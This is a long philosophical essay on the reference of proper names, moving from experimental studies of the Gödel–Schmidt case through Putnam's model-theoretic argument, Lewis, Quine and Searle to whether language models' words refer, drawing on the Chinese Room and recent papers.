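Searle and Kripke agreed that an ordinary speaker would still refer to Gödel if Schmidt had proved the theorem. In 2004, Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published an experiment to find out how widely people share this judgement. They compared Western and East Asian participants, whom *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, 2012) describes as American and Chinese.

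The participants read about John, who learned in college that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. He can state the theorem accurately but has heard nothing else about Gödel. As in Kripke's story, Gödel had stolen the proof from Schmidt. The researchers asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the true author of the proof or the thief. According to figures Machery later gave, 58 per cent of the Westerners chose the thief, which is Kripke's answer, but only 29 per cent of the East Asians did. The researchers concluded that intuitions about reference vary between cultures, which raised doubts about theories that rely on them.

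Even if the difference is real, it does not favour Searle over Kripke. Ichikawa and colleagues note that a causal descriptivist would also choose (B), because the man who stole the proof is at the origin of the chain. Searle would choose (B) too, if John uses the name as other people do. At most, the experiment tests theories on which a speaker's description of a famous deed fixes the reference.

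Genoveva Martí objects that participants who held such a theory could hardly have understood the story. If they knew Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem, on their theory the sentence "Gödel was not the author of this theorem" would be a contradiction. Ichikawa and colleagues think this is roughly right, although someone who knew Gödel for other work could have followed the story.

The most common complaint is that the question is ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish speaker's reference, a relation between a person and what she is talking about, from semantic reference, a relation between an expression in her language and what it stands for. In Kripke's example of the leaf-raker, the speaker's referent is Smith and the semantic referent is Jones. Philosophers still disagree about how much the speaker's referent matters. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt (2025) replies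 to Jessica Pepp. She is one of several philosophers influenced by Donnellan who deny that each use of a name refers to the thing that was given the name at the start of the chain behind that use.

Kripke's claim about Gödel concerns semantic reference, but the researchers asked whom John was "talking about", which participants may have taken as a question about speaker's reference. Machery and Stich replied that participants could not have read it that way, because the question mentioned no particular remark of John's from which they could infer his intentions.

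Heck tested this reply with a story about a girl called Grace, who wrongly believes that her neighbour Bob used to play professional baseball. Lily, whom Grace has never met, lives in the same building and did play professionally. Heck asked 39 people whom Grace is talking about when she uses the phrase "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines", and 38 chose Bob. The phrase itself fits Lily, so those 38 must have been thinking of what Grace would mean by it, even though the question mentioned no particular remark.

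In a 2015 study, Machery, Justin Sytsma and Max Deutsch tried to remove the ambiguity by asking whom John was "actually" talking about, regardless of whom he intended to talk about. This made little difference. Heck tried similar wording on 43 first-year students, with a story in which two people see a hired worker skimming a neighbour's pool and mistake him for the neighbour. If the wording had limited the question to semantic reference, the students should have chosen the neighbour, but 23 chose the worker.

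Machery and his colleagues also changed the story. In the new version, John tells his roommate that Gödel probably won a huge number of awards for the proof. Only the thief could have won them, so the researchers reasoned that John must intend to talk about him. Anyone thinking of speaker's reference should choose (B), and any remaining (A) answers should concern semantic reference. This time 74 per cent of the Americans and 56 per cent of the Chinese participants chose (B). More people in both groups gave Kripke's answer than in 2004, but a difference between the groups remained.

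Heck replies that John also intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem, since he thinks the prover and the prizewinner are the same man. Participants could therefore choose (A) even if they were thinking about John's intentions. Heck's surveys are small, but they show that neither the lack of a particular remark nor the word "actually" reliably makes people think about semantic reference. They do not explain why the two groups answered differently, and Heck does not claim to have ruled out a cultural difference.

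Ichikawa and colleagues suggest watching what people do when they learn the facts. In their example, a woman knows Aristotle only as the author of the *Republic* and says that Aristotle commits a fallacy in one passage of it. She then learns that Plato wrote the book. If her description fixed the reference of "Aristotle", her remark was true and she has no reason to withdraw it. On Kripke's theory, she should withdraw it, though she may add that she had meant to say something true about the book's author. On Searle's theory, her reaction should depend on which content mattered more to her when she spoke. Devitt reports that later experiments on how people use names, including one he ran with Nicolas Porot, support Kripke's judgements about ignorant and mistaken speakers.

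Ichikawa and colleagues also think that Kripke's argument depends much less on the Gödel–Schmidt case than the experimenters supposed, because he had already made his main point with the Feynman case. If he was wrong about "Gödel", they think, then a few more names than he thought have their reference fixed by a description, as "Neptune" does.

Heck argues for Kripke's conclusion about Gödel without relying on anyone's immediate reaction to the story. Suppose John's logic teacher, Toni, tells him during the week that Gödel was an Austrian mathematician who was born in 1906 and studied in Vienna. John can now talk about Gödel, although these facts may fit many people. On Friday she tells him that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If Schmidt actually proved it, a theory of famous deeds implies that John stops referring to Gödel and starts referring to Schmidt, just because he has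 acquired a belief that fits only one person. Heck finds this absurd, since John and Toni have been talking about the same man all week and nothing she said on Friday could have changed that.

Searle avoids this result, because John can still think of Gödel as the man Toni and others call "Gödel". This parasitic content matches what the conversation requires, that John and Toni use the name for the same man. If John needs that content to refer to Gödel, Searle has explained how he does so. If John could have followed the conversation just as well without it, as the child seems to do when she asks about Paris, the content correctly describes his reference but does not fix it.

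## Whether internal content can single out anything

On Searle's theory, a student's use of "Gödel" refers to Gödel because she thinks of him as the man her community calls by that name. This explains what one word refers to by appealing to a thought that is already about a community, a word and the practice of calling people by names. If content fixes the reference of symbols, something must make the content about one thing and not another.

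Putnam raised the most general form of the difficulty in the late 1970s. His argument is called "model-theoretic" because it uses model theory, the branch of logic that studies which interpretations make sentences true.

### Three objects, rearranged

PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* describes the easiest version, in which the word "cat" applies to cherries without any change in which sentences are true. Suppose the world contains only Felix the cat, the mat he is lying on, and a cherry. An interpretation assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each predicate, and a set of ordered pairs to each relation word. Now permute the objects, so that the cherry takes Felix's place, Felix takes the mat's place, and the mat takes the cherry's place:

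| Expression | Intended interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | the cherry |
| "cat" | {Felix} | {the cherry} |
| "mat" | {the mat} | {Felix} |
| "cherry" | {the cherry} | {the mat} |
| "is on" | {(Felix, the mat)} | {(the cherry, Felix)} |

"Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now stands for the cherry and "cat" applies to it. "A cat is on a mat" is true because the new relation holds between the cherry and Felix. "Felix is a cherry" is still false, because "cherry" now applies only to the mat.

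The same holds for every other sentence. Let I be the intended interpretation, J the new one, and π the permutation. For any name n and predicate P,

J(n) = π(I(n)) and J(P) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(P)}

Since π never maps two objects to the same object, J(n) is in J(P) if and only if I(n) is in I(P). The same holds for relations. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed, and "everything" and "something" still range over the same three objects. So every sentence keeps its truth value. The same reasoning applies to a domain of any size.

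The new interpretation assigns "is on" a different set of pairs instead of its usual one, and nothing in the list of true sentences excludes that set. So the fact that the cherry is not on Felix, in the ordinary sense of "on", does not rule out the interpretation.

Looking at other possible worlds does not help either. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam defined two artificial kinds, cats* and mats*, whose members depend on what the world is like:

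| What the world is like | Cats* are | Mats* are |
|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| Some cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

In the first two cases a cat* is on a mat*. In the third case no cat* is on a mat*, because no cherry is on a quark. "A cat* is on a mat*" therefore has the same truth value as "A cat is on a mat" in every possible world. Two speakers could agree about the circumstances in which the sentence would be true and still use its words to refer to different things.

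*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) points out that a detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" by a description because his other words already refer. Lewis calls this local descriptivism and thinks it contains much of the truth about reference, but it does not explain how the other words came to refer. What he calls global descriptivism would introduce the whole vocabulary at once, by stipulating that words refer to whatever would make the speakers' total theory true. The absurd consequence is that almost any consistent theory would be true, provided the world contains enough things, because some interpretation makes it true. If speakers in the three-object world believed that Felix was a dog and that no dog was a cat, "dog" could apply to Felix and "cat" to the cherry, and they would be right. People could be wrong only about how many things there are. The mathematician Max Newman made essentially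 this point against Russell in 1928.

Searle did not think that intentional content is a theory written in words. Lewis also thought it was better to start with beliefs and desires than with language, but he expected this to move the problem, not avoid it. If beliefs are like sentences in the head, we can permute the objects they are about as easily as we can permute the objects that words refer to.

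### Just more theory

Putnam argued that we cannot rule out the new interpretation by replying that "Felix" refers to Felix because he, and not the cherry, causes people to use the name. This reply only adds sentences to the theory, and they can be reinterpreted like the rest. Suppose the domain also includes a particular utterance of "Felix", called u, and the theory includes the sentences "Felix caused u" and "A name refers to whatever caused its utterance". On the intended interpretation, "caused" stands for the pair (Felix, u). If the permutation leaves u unchanged, "caused" then stands for the pair (the cherry, u), and "Felix caused u" is still true. "Refers" changes in the same way, so the causal theory of reference is also true on the new interpretation and cannot rule it out.

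Lewis, following Devitt, replies that this confuses two requirements. The first is that an interpretation make the *sentences* of the causal theory true, and the new interpretation meets it. The second, which a causal theorist means, is that the interpretation assign to "Felix" the thing that in fact caused u. The new interpretation fails the second because it assigns the cherry, which did not cause u. Putnam can ask what "caused" refers to in this reply, and can ask again after every further answer. Lewis compares this with the tactics of a sceptic who cannot lose under the rules of debate. The causal theorist's answer may still be correct, and the words she states it in may refer because of the very connection she describes.

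This is a good answer for anyone who thinks causes outside the mind fix reference, but it helps Searle less. Lewis thinks the "just more theory" reply comes from a deeper idea, that speakers make a theory of reference true by intending their words to work that way. If they did, every constraint would be one more thing they think, and so part of the theory that needs interpreting. He concludes that "Referring isn't just something we do", and advises causal theorists not to replace the causal connection with a description of it, as causal descriptivists do. Searle's causal self-reference puts the connection into the content of an experience. If that content needed interpreting, one could reinterpret "is causing this experience" along with everything else.

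Putnam later turned his model-theoretic argument against indirect realism, the view that people are directly aware only of inner impressions caused by outside things. In *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, Reynolds thinks that Putnam's earlier replies to causal theorists make more sense if the argument is aimed at indirect realism, and that a causal theorist has reason to adopt direct realism about perception. Searle was already a direct realist. He held that a woman who sees a station wagon is aware of the car and not of a picture of it, but he still had to explain how her experience comes to present a car.

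### Searle, Quine and the first person

Searle answers that a thought, unlike a symbol, needs no interpretation to be about something. The ink marks "It will rain" have derived intentionality, because writers and readers give them their meaning and could have given them another. Ava's belief that it will rain has original intentionality, which means that it is about rain without anyone having to use or interpret it. A belief about cherries would be a different belief. On this view, the permutation argument shows only that symbols do not determine their own interpretation.

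His case for this draws on a reply to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without dictionaries or bilinguals. A native speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". "Undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit" would fit the evidence equally well, because whenever one of these is in view, so are the others. If the linguist also adjusts the translation of words such as "same" and "another", even long conversations might not reveal a difference. Gregory's *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection* describes two linguists who use rival translation manuals to talk to the same man by a campfire. All three enjoy the conversation, but afterwards one linguist thinks it was about religion and the other thinks it was about particle physics.

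Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. He held that this is also true of our own language, and Hossein Khani quotes his reason in *Quine and First-Person Authority*. Someone could translate English into the foreign language with one translation manual and back with another, and "rabbit" might come back as "undetached rabbit part".

Searle replied in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, an article of 1987. He begins with Quine's behaviourist assumptions, on which the objective facts about meaning consist only of stimulations of the nerve endings and dispositions to respond to them with sounds. He then turns Quine's argument around:

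1. If such dispositions are all there is to meaning, there is no fact about whether a speaker means *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part*.
2. A speaker knows from her own case that she means the one and not the other.
3. Therefore, such dispositions are not all there is to meaning.

In *Consciousness and Language* (2002), Searle explains why he had to answer Quine. If Quine's argument worked for words, it would also work for beliefs and desires, and a theory of intentionality would have nothing definite to describe.

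Searle added that nobody could understand Quine's thesis without grasping the difference between a rabbit and a rabbit stage. Gregory answers that one need only notice that choosing one translation over the other requires changes elsewhere in the manual. Quine had said that speakers can in practice take their own language at face value. Searle objected that a consistent behaviourist is not entitled to this, because for a behaviourist "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy". Gregory thinks that when Searle looks inward he finds only a habit of taking English at face value, like that of a hunter who is told to spear a rabbit and does not ask whether a rabbit stage would do.

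One of Searle's examples is weaker than his general argument. John says in English that there is a rabbit over there. Henri translates this into French using "stade de lapin" (rabbit stage), and Pierre using "partie de lapin" (rabbit part). Searle says that both have mistranslated John. The lecture handout *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020) finds this too easy, since everyone already knows how to translate "stade" and "partie". Quine's rival manuals would differ about those words too.

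Hossein Khani objects that Quine could not give up behaviourism without damaging the rest of his philosophy, because behaviourism follows from his physicalism, the view that nothing changes without some physical change. But brains are physical too, so a physicalist can accept that meaning depends on more than outward behaviour. Searle compares consciousness in the brain with digestion in the stomach, so the facts he wants to add are biological.

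The more serious difficulty is that the second premise establishes less than Searle needs. The sentence "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" does not help, because it remains true under a permutation. Searle can reply that he relies on the speaker's knowledge, not her sentence. That knowledge is a reasonable basis for rejecting Quine's conclusion, just as Lewis rejects Putnam's before he knows exactly where the argument fails. But a speaker can know that she means rabbits without knowing what makes this so, and her knowledge does not show that the explanation lies inside her. Oscar₁, for example, knows that he means water by "water", which Putnam never denied.

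Calling the content intrinsic therefore only states what needs explaining. Putnam allowed that a supernatural power of grasping things might escape his argument, and Lewis asks why grasping a cat with the mind should settle reference any better than holding her in one's hands. Searle claimed no such power, but Lewis's question still applies to him because he does not explain how a brain state comes to set one condition of satisfaction rather than another.

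### Natural referents

Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the referents themselves. Most sets of things are miscellaneous, and so are most composite objects, such as his example of one made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink of a sentence, a sparrow and his left shoe. But a few properties and kinds mark real similarities. Lewis holds that these natural properties and kinds are more eligible as referents, whatever speakers think about them.

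Naturalness comes in degrees. Mass and charge are perfectly natural. Being a cat is less natural, because defining it in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, and a random collection would need a far longer one. Lewis even allows reference to very unnatural properties, such as being grue, which Nelson Goodman defined so that it applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. The correct interpretation best balances making the speakers' theory true with giving their words natural referents.

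In the three-object world, letting "cat" apply to cherries doesn't make the interpretation less natural, since cherries are about as natural a kind as cats. Reinterpreting "is on" does. The new interpretation needs a relation that the cherry bears to Felix although it is not on him, and in a larger world such a relation would be a collection of unconnected pairs. So the intended interpretation is more natural overall. A theory can also be false again, because the interpretations that would make it true may require referents that are too unnatural.

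The naturalness constraint leaves some reference indeterminate. Lewis admits in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. The constraint also cannot distinguish exact duplicates. If Twin Earth mirrored Earth perfectly, swapping every object with its double would leave all natural properties and relations unchanged, so naturalness cannot determine that a woman is thinking about the rabbit in her lap rather than the one in her double's lap. Lewis lets descriptions mention the speaker, which would distinguish the two rabbits, but only if something has already fixed what "I" refers to.

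Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, doubts that naturalness helps fix reference independently of what speakers think. "Gold" refers to the element and not to the mixed category of gold and fool's gold. But people who learn the facts about the two substances also judge that only the element is gold, which suggests that they already meant a natural kind. Chalmers adds that if naturalness could override the judgements of informed and reflective speakers, "Europe" might refer to a tidy rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. If naturalness never overrides those judgements, speakers' own understanding seems to determine almost all reference, and an outside constraint might be needed only for the word "natural". Van der Gaast (2014), in *A Defense of Russellian Descriptivism*, makes the related objection that Lewis's solution implies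 errors about the external world that nobody could ever correct.

Searle could not adopt Lewis's constraint without giving up internalism. Under that constraint, two people might be alike in everything they think and experience, yet refer to different things because different properties were natural in their worlds. Lewis repeats Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head. Searle could write naturalness into the content, so that a speaker thinks of gold as the natural kind to which certain samples belong. But something would then have to make that thought about naturalness.

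### Content from experience

Other philosophers have tried to explain what Searle took as given. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that some intentionality comes from what it is like to have an experience. Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have since developed theories of this phenomenal intentionality. When a ball looks red and round to someone, her experience presents something as red and round without her having to interpret it. A brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences would share this content.

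Horgan and Tienson apply the idea to Quine's example. In their view, what it is like to think of a rabbit differs from what it is like to think of a collection of undetached rabbit parts. If so, when Searle's speaker knows what she means, she knows something internal to her. The permutation argument assigns new objects to symbols without changing the symbols themselves. An experience of roundness could not be given new content this way, because its content is part of what the experience is like.

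Horgan and Tienson accept that what a person refers to by "water" depends on her surroundings as well as her experience. Her experience sets a condition on what her thought refers to, and the liquid around her, H₂O, meets it, much as in Searle's account of Twin Earth.

It is harder to believe that every thought has a distinctive feel. Georgalis objects that nobody has said what a belief feels like, and doubts that such a feeling could help solve other philosophical problems.

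Quarks illustrate the problem, since nobody has ever seen or felt one. When Georgalis thinks that up quarks have colour, perhaps the words run through his mind, or he pictures a tiny ball, but none of that fits up quarks better than down quarks. Kriegel holds that states without experiential content of their own have whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to them. This raises Quine's question of why two ideal interpreters could not use rival translation manuals, unless the subject's conscious experiences rule one out. Mendelovici answers that what is immediately before the mind may be thin, but that the thinker is disposed to accept that it stands for something richer. A physicist has many further thoughts that could supply the richer content. Someone who knows almost nothing about quarks may only be able to say that he means whatever physicists mean, in which case he is relying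 on borrowed reference again.

Experience could still help a person single out unobserved things indirectly, if they can think of a quark, for example, as part of what caused certain marks on a screen. If Searle was right that causation can be part of the content of experience, then experience can supply the causal relation this thought uses to connect the marks to the quark. Otherwise, "cause" must get its content from somewhere else.

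### Information and function

The American philosophers Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan explained content by how an organism's states are connected with things around it, without appealing to consciousness. Such theories therefore bear on whether the internal states of language models are about anything.

A tree's rings carry information about its age because their number depends on how many years the tree has grown. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske proposed that a thought of cats gets its content in roughly this way, from the information it carried while the thinker was learning to recognise cats. This would exclude the permuted interpretation for the reason Lewis gave, which is that the cats have to be connected with the thought, whether or not anyone has a theory of the connection.

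Correlation theories of content have difficulty explaining error. Suppose that on dark nights a fox also makes Ava think "cat". Her thought is then correlated with a class wider than cats, which includes foxes in the dark. If correlation determined content, she would be thinking of that wider class, and her thought would be true of the fox. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes "cat or fox in the dark". Dretske's restriction to the learning period does not quite solve it, because a fox on a dark night would have produced the same thought during that period too, even if none happened to pass.

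Fodor proposed that a cause produces errors if it has its effect only because another cause does, and not the other way round. He called this asymmetric dependence. Foxes make Ava think "cat" only because cats do, so if cats stopped having this effect, foxes would too. But cats would still make her think "cat" if she learned to recognise foxes in the dark. The test therefore correctly counts her thought about the fox as an error. Critics ask why the dependence runs in that direction, since the obvious explanation is that Ava already means *cat* and mistakes the fox for one.

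In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan explained representation in terms of biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by doing so, and a diseased heart has this function even when it fails to perform it. The same reasoning applies to a signal in a frog's visual system that makes the frog snap its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the signal represents food, and a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has made a mistake. This explains error better than correlation does, because something can have a function that it seldom performs.

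But functions may not be precise enough. The things the frog's ancestors ate were food, but they were also flies and small dark moving things, and philosophers who accept this approach disagree about which of these the frog represents. Quine's example raises a similar problem, because any signal that carries information about rabbits also carries information about undetached rabbit parts, and an animal that eats one also eats the other. Fodor thought that the way people combine concepts in inferences could separate such cases. If he was right, connections with the environment are not the whole explanation.

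These theories also give up internalism. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory nothing in it has a function and it has no beliefs, although it would talk just as Davidson did. Millikan accepted this consequence, but someone who agrees with Searle that the brain is all people have for representing the world will see it as a reason to reject the theory.

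### A small base

Chalmers draws a different lesson from the failure of global descriptivism, which is that descriptions might still fix the reference of nearly every word if a few primitive terms refer in some other way. For example, suppose that in the three-object world something other than the speakers' theory ties "is on" to the pair (Felix, the mat). A permutation must then leave that pair unchanged, so it maps Felix and the mat to themselves, and therefore the cherry to itself too. Fixing this one relation restores the intended reference of every other word.

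In a more symmetrical world, the base also needs something particular. If we add a second cat, Tom, on a second mat, we can swap the cats and swap their mats without changing which pairs satisfy "is on", so "Felix" might name Tom. But if Felix alone is causing a certain experience, e, and the base also fixes "causes" and "this experience", the swap would require Tom to cause e. He does not, so "Felix" can only name Felix. Searle used these same two elements when he defined "water" as the same liquid as whatever is causing this visual experience.

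Chalmers calls a constraint theory-external if its force does not come from what speakers believe or are disposed to judge. Such a constraint can still be in the mind. His two main candidates for fixing the base, acquaintance and inferential role, could both belong to the thinker. Acquaintance, a direct awareness of something, seems suited to the qualities of experience, to "I" and to "now". Inferential role, the pattern of inferences in which a thinker uses a term, seems suited to logic and mathematics, and perhaps to the idea of a law of nature. It may also explain why a non-primitive word is connected with one description rather than another, which Lewis's naturalness does not explain. So Putnam's argument refutes the view that a theory alone fixes reference, but not Searle's view that the resources of the mind do.

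Whether they suffice depends on how acquaintance and inferential role work. In a puzzle of Kripke's, a person disposed to answer "5" when asked for 65 + 78 might be adding badly, or he might be correctly performing another operation, quaddition, which agrees with addition only for smaller numbers. His dispositions do not determine which he is doing. Chalmers suggests that facts about how the person *ought* to reason might settle the question, or that the greater naturalness of addition might. The second suggestion gives Lewis's constraint a limited role after all, though the constraint still cannot overrule informed judgement.

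Acquaintance also needs explaining, because it is already a relation between a thinker and a thing. Chalmers suspects that consciousness explains it, and he leans toward the view that perceptual experience consists in a basic awareness of certain qualities. He admits that this comes close to treating the most basic kind of reference as having no further explanation. Searle said much the same about intentional states in general. But Chalmers leaves unexplained only how thoughts are about a few qualities and about the thinker herself, and he appeals to descriptions and inferences to explain thoughts about cats, Gödel and quarks.

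## Whether a language model's words refer

Searle held that a belief is about something without anyone interpreting it, whereas ink marks get their meaning from people. In 1980 he relied on this contrast to argue that a computer does not think about anything merely because it runs a program. A language model is a program that engineers train to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. It then produces new text one piece at a time. If it writes "Gödel was born in 1906", a reader will naturally take this to be about Gödel. Philosophers disagree about whether the name on the screen refers to him, as it would if a student had typed it, or is only a pattern that looks like his name.

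### The Chinese Room

Searle's article "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) discussed programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program like those Roger Schank's group developed at Yale could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not include this detail. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

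Searle imagined doing the program's work himself, in Chinese, which he could not read. He sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He does everything the computer does, yet he doesn't know what the stories are about, or even that they are stories.

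In a version Searle gave later, the argument runs:

1. A program specifies operations on symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Operating on symbols by their form is not enough to produce contents.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The Chinese room supports the third premise. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine. He also allowed that an artificial device might think if it had the brain's causal powers, but he thought a program alone could not give it those powers.

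The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word. This answer is not conclusive, because something he carries out in his head might understand Chinese even if he does not, just as one computer can run a second without using its data. But Searle was right that the reply gives no reason to think the system understands, apart from its good answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers are enough.

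The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, so that some of its symbols are connected with real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough, and he thought the robot would not help. Some of the characters reaching the man might come from a camera, and some of those he passes out might move the robot's arms, but he would not know this and would still only be matching shapes. Fodor objected at the time that the right causal connections could give the symbols content whether or not the man knew about them. Searle's answer depends on the premise that only something a thinker can use could determine what he is thinking about, and externalists about "water" reject that premise.

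### Two claims that can come apart

Searle's position on machines combines two claims:

- Intentional content fixes what a name refers to.
- Running a program is not enough to produce intentional content.

Someone could accept Searle's view that intentional content fixes reference but reject his view that running a program doesn't produce such content. A model might then represent Gödel parasitically, as the man people call "Gödel", and its use of the name would refer to him for the same reason as the student's. Someone who accepted only Searle's view about programs could say that a model has no thoughts about anybody, but that its names might still refer because of where they came from.

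A model's words could still have meaning even if Searle was right on both points. He allowed that sentences, maps and diagrams have derived intentionality. An encyclopedia has no beliefs, but "Gödel" on its pages refers to Gödel because its authors used the name for him. Searle warned against confusing derived intentionality with mere metaphor, such as calling a dry lawn thirsty. So on his theory, a model's words can refer if they get their reference from somebody's mental states, which could be those of the model's readers, the people who wrote its training text, or the engineers who built it.

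If a model's words refer only because readers interpret them that way, then the truth of its sentences also depends on readers. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give the example "Peano taught in Bologna", which would be false only under users' interpretations. They think this could shift too much of the burden of truth onto the people who read a model's output. People who check an encyclopedia assume that it was right or wrong about Peano before they opened it, and people who check a model's answers usually assume the same.

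### Words with a history

Several researchers have called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability without meaning anything. One argument for this view is that a model trained only on text has never seen or touched what the text is about. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) uses Kripke and Putnam to answer this argument.

They compare two ways in which the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace them. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends them in a text message. Luke has only just heard of Peano, from an article consisting of one sentence, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Now suppose that a model learns the name from the same sentence and produces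 the same claim. The argument about the model can be set out as follows:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never met him and what he has read about him is false.
2. Therefore, reference does not require experience of the bearer, true beliefs about him or the ability to recognise him.
3. Luke's use differs from the ants' pattern because it goes back to Peano through a series of earlier uses.
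4. The text from which the model learned the name also goes back to Peano.
5. Therefore, if the model continues that series in the right way, its "Peano" refers to Peano too.

Whether the condition in the last step is met depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence that it does is that models converse in apparently ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have shown that the condition is met. They also reject some reasons for doubt. For example, using "elm" may require being able to infer that an elm is a tree, but models are best at learning connections between words.

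They end with the story of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to hold conversations. Most people would say that he has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks that isolation from the world rules out reference. It gives weaker support to the claim that language models' words refer, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants things. Someone who doubts that models have intentions can agree about Izzy and still deny that a model's words refer.

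In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues against what he calls naïve externalism, the view that a word's history alone grounds its reference. He relies on a theory on which we explain why one thing is the case rather than another by citing a difference between them. History explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because earlier speakers encountered H₂O and never XYZ. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water those speakers encountered also contained oxygen, so both have the same place in the word's history.

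One could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O and not to pure oxygen. Ostertag answers that chemists also use the word in different ways. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction wants something different from one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes. Speakers would therefore have to defer to the right class of uses, which seems hard to do without the beliefs and discriminating abilities that the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

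This is the qua problem, which also arose in Searle's argument about baptisms. It refutes the idea that causal history alone first attaches a word to a thing. But the model does not have to attach "water" to anything. If the thoughts of earlier speakers settled that the word was for the liquid and not for one of its elements, later users can inherit the result, as Luke does with "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen describe the model's input as text with a history of *referential* use, and that history can include what people had in mind.

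Ostertag's other, more damaging point is that Kripke also required the receiver of a name to intend to keep its reference, so having text with the right history is not enough. He accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but he doubts either is true.

### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy first object to the argument's scope. Its examples are all names and words for natural kinds, but many other words do not lead back to a person or a substance. It is unclear what "democracy" would lead back to. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a model has no obvious location. The objection fairly limits what Mandelkern and Linzen could claim, but it does not affect names like "Peano."

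They also point out that models process text in tokens, which need not be words. One widely used system splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that such fragments have the relevant kind of causal history. But a typesetter who sets "Peano" one letter at a time has still set a name that refers to Peano. Reference depends on whether the finished word continues an earlier use, which it can do however a machine assembles it.

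In another example, a model learns only from photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. Baggio and Murphy think we could obviously learn nothing about reference from its output, however fluent. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because those trails have no history of referential use. But the example raises a difficulty for their evidence, because this model would converse just as well as one that had learned from an encyclopedia. We therefore cannot tell from ordinary conversation whether a model's words have the right history.

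The rejoinder's most interesting argument comes from the philosophers of language Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja. They accept that things outside a speaker's mind may help determine what her words refer to, but argue that her mental states determine *how* her words refer, and so whether outside facts matter at all. This is close to Searle's reply to Kripke, that the chain matters to a speaker's reference only because of the content in her mind. If Cohnitz and Haukioja are right, and models lack the mental structures that would make a history relevant, as Baggio and Murphy claim, then a history cannot give a model's words their reference in the way it does for people. But this only rules out reference that belongs to the model itself. An encyclopedia also lacks these structures, yet its words refer, and its writers' mental states determine how.

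Baggio and Murphy do not adopt this solution, because they think that people refer and words do not. Their internalism also differs from Searle's. They follow Noam Chomsky and others in regarding words as instructions to the mind, whereas Searle thought that content sets conditions that things in the world may satisfy. They still want to say that a model's claims are true or false, so they suggest that its text can be *about* electrons without referring to them. It is hard to see what this distinction achieves. If being about electrons is enough to make the text true or false of them, then aboutness does what reference was supposed to do. If it is not enough, they have not explained what makes the text false when it misdescribes electrons.

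### Can a model keep a name's reference?

Whether a model can meet Kripke's condition depends on what it takes to intend to keep a word's reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the view that a speaker must think about her community and what it calls people, since small children use names without doing so. They find it more plausible that she must have some implicit aim of using the word as others do, and they leave open whether a model could have such an aim. People readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, but a sceptic could answer that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

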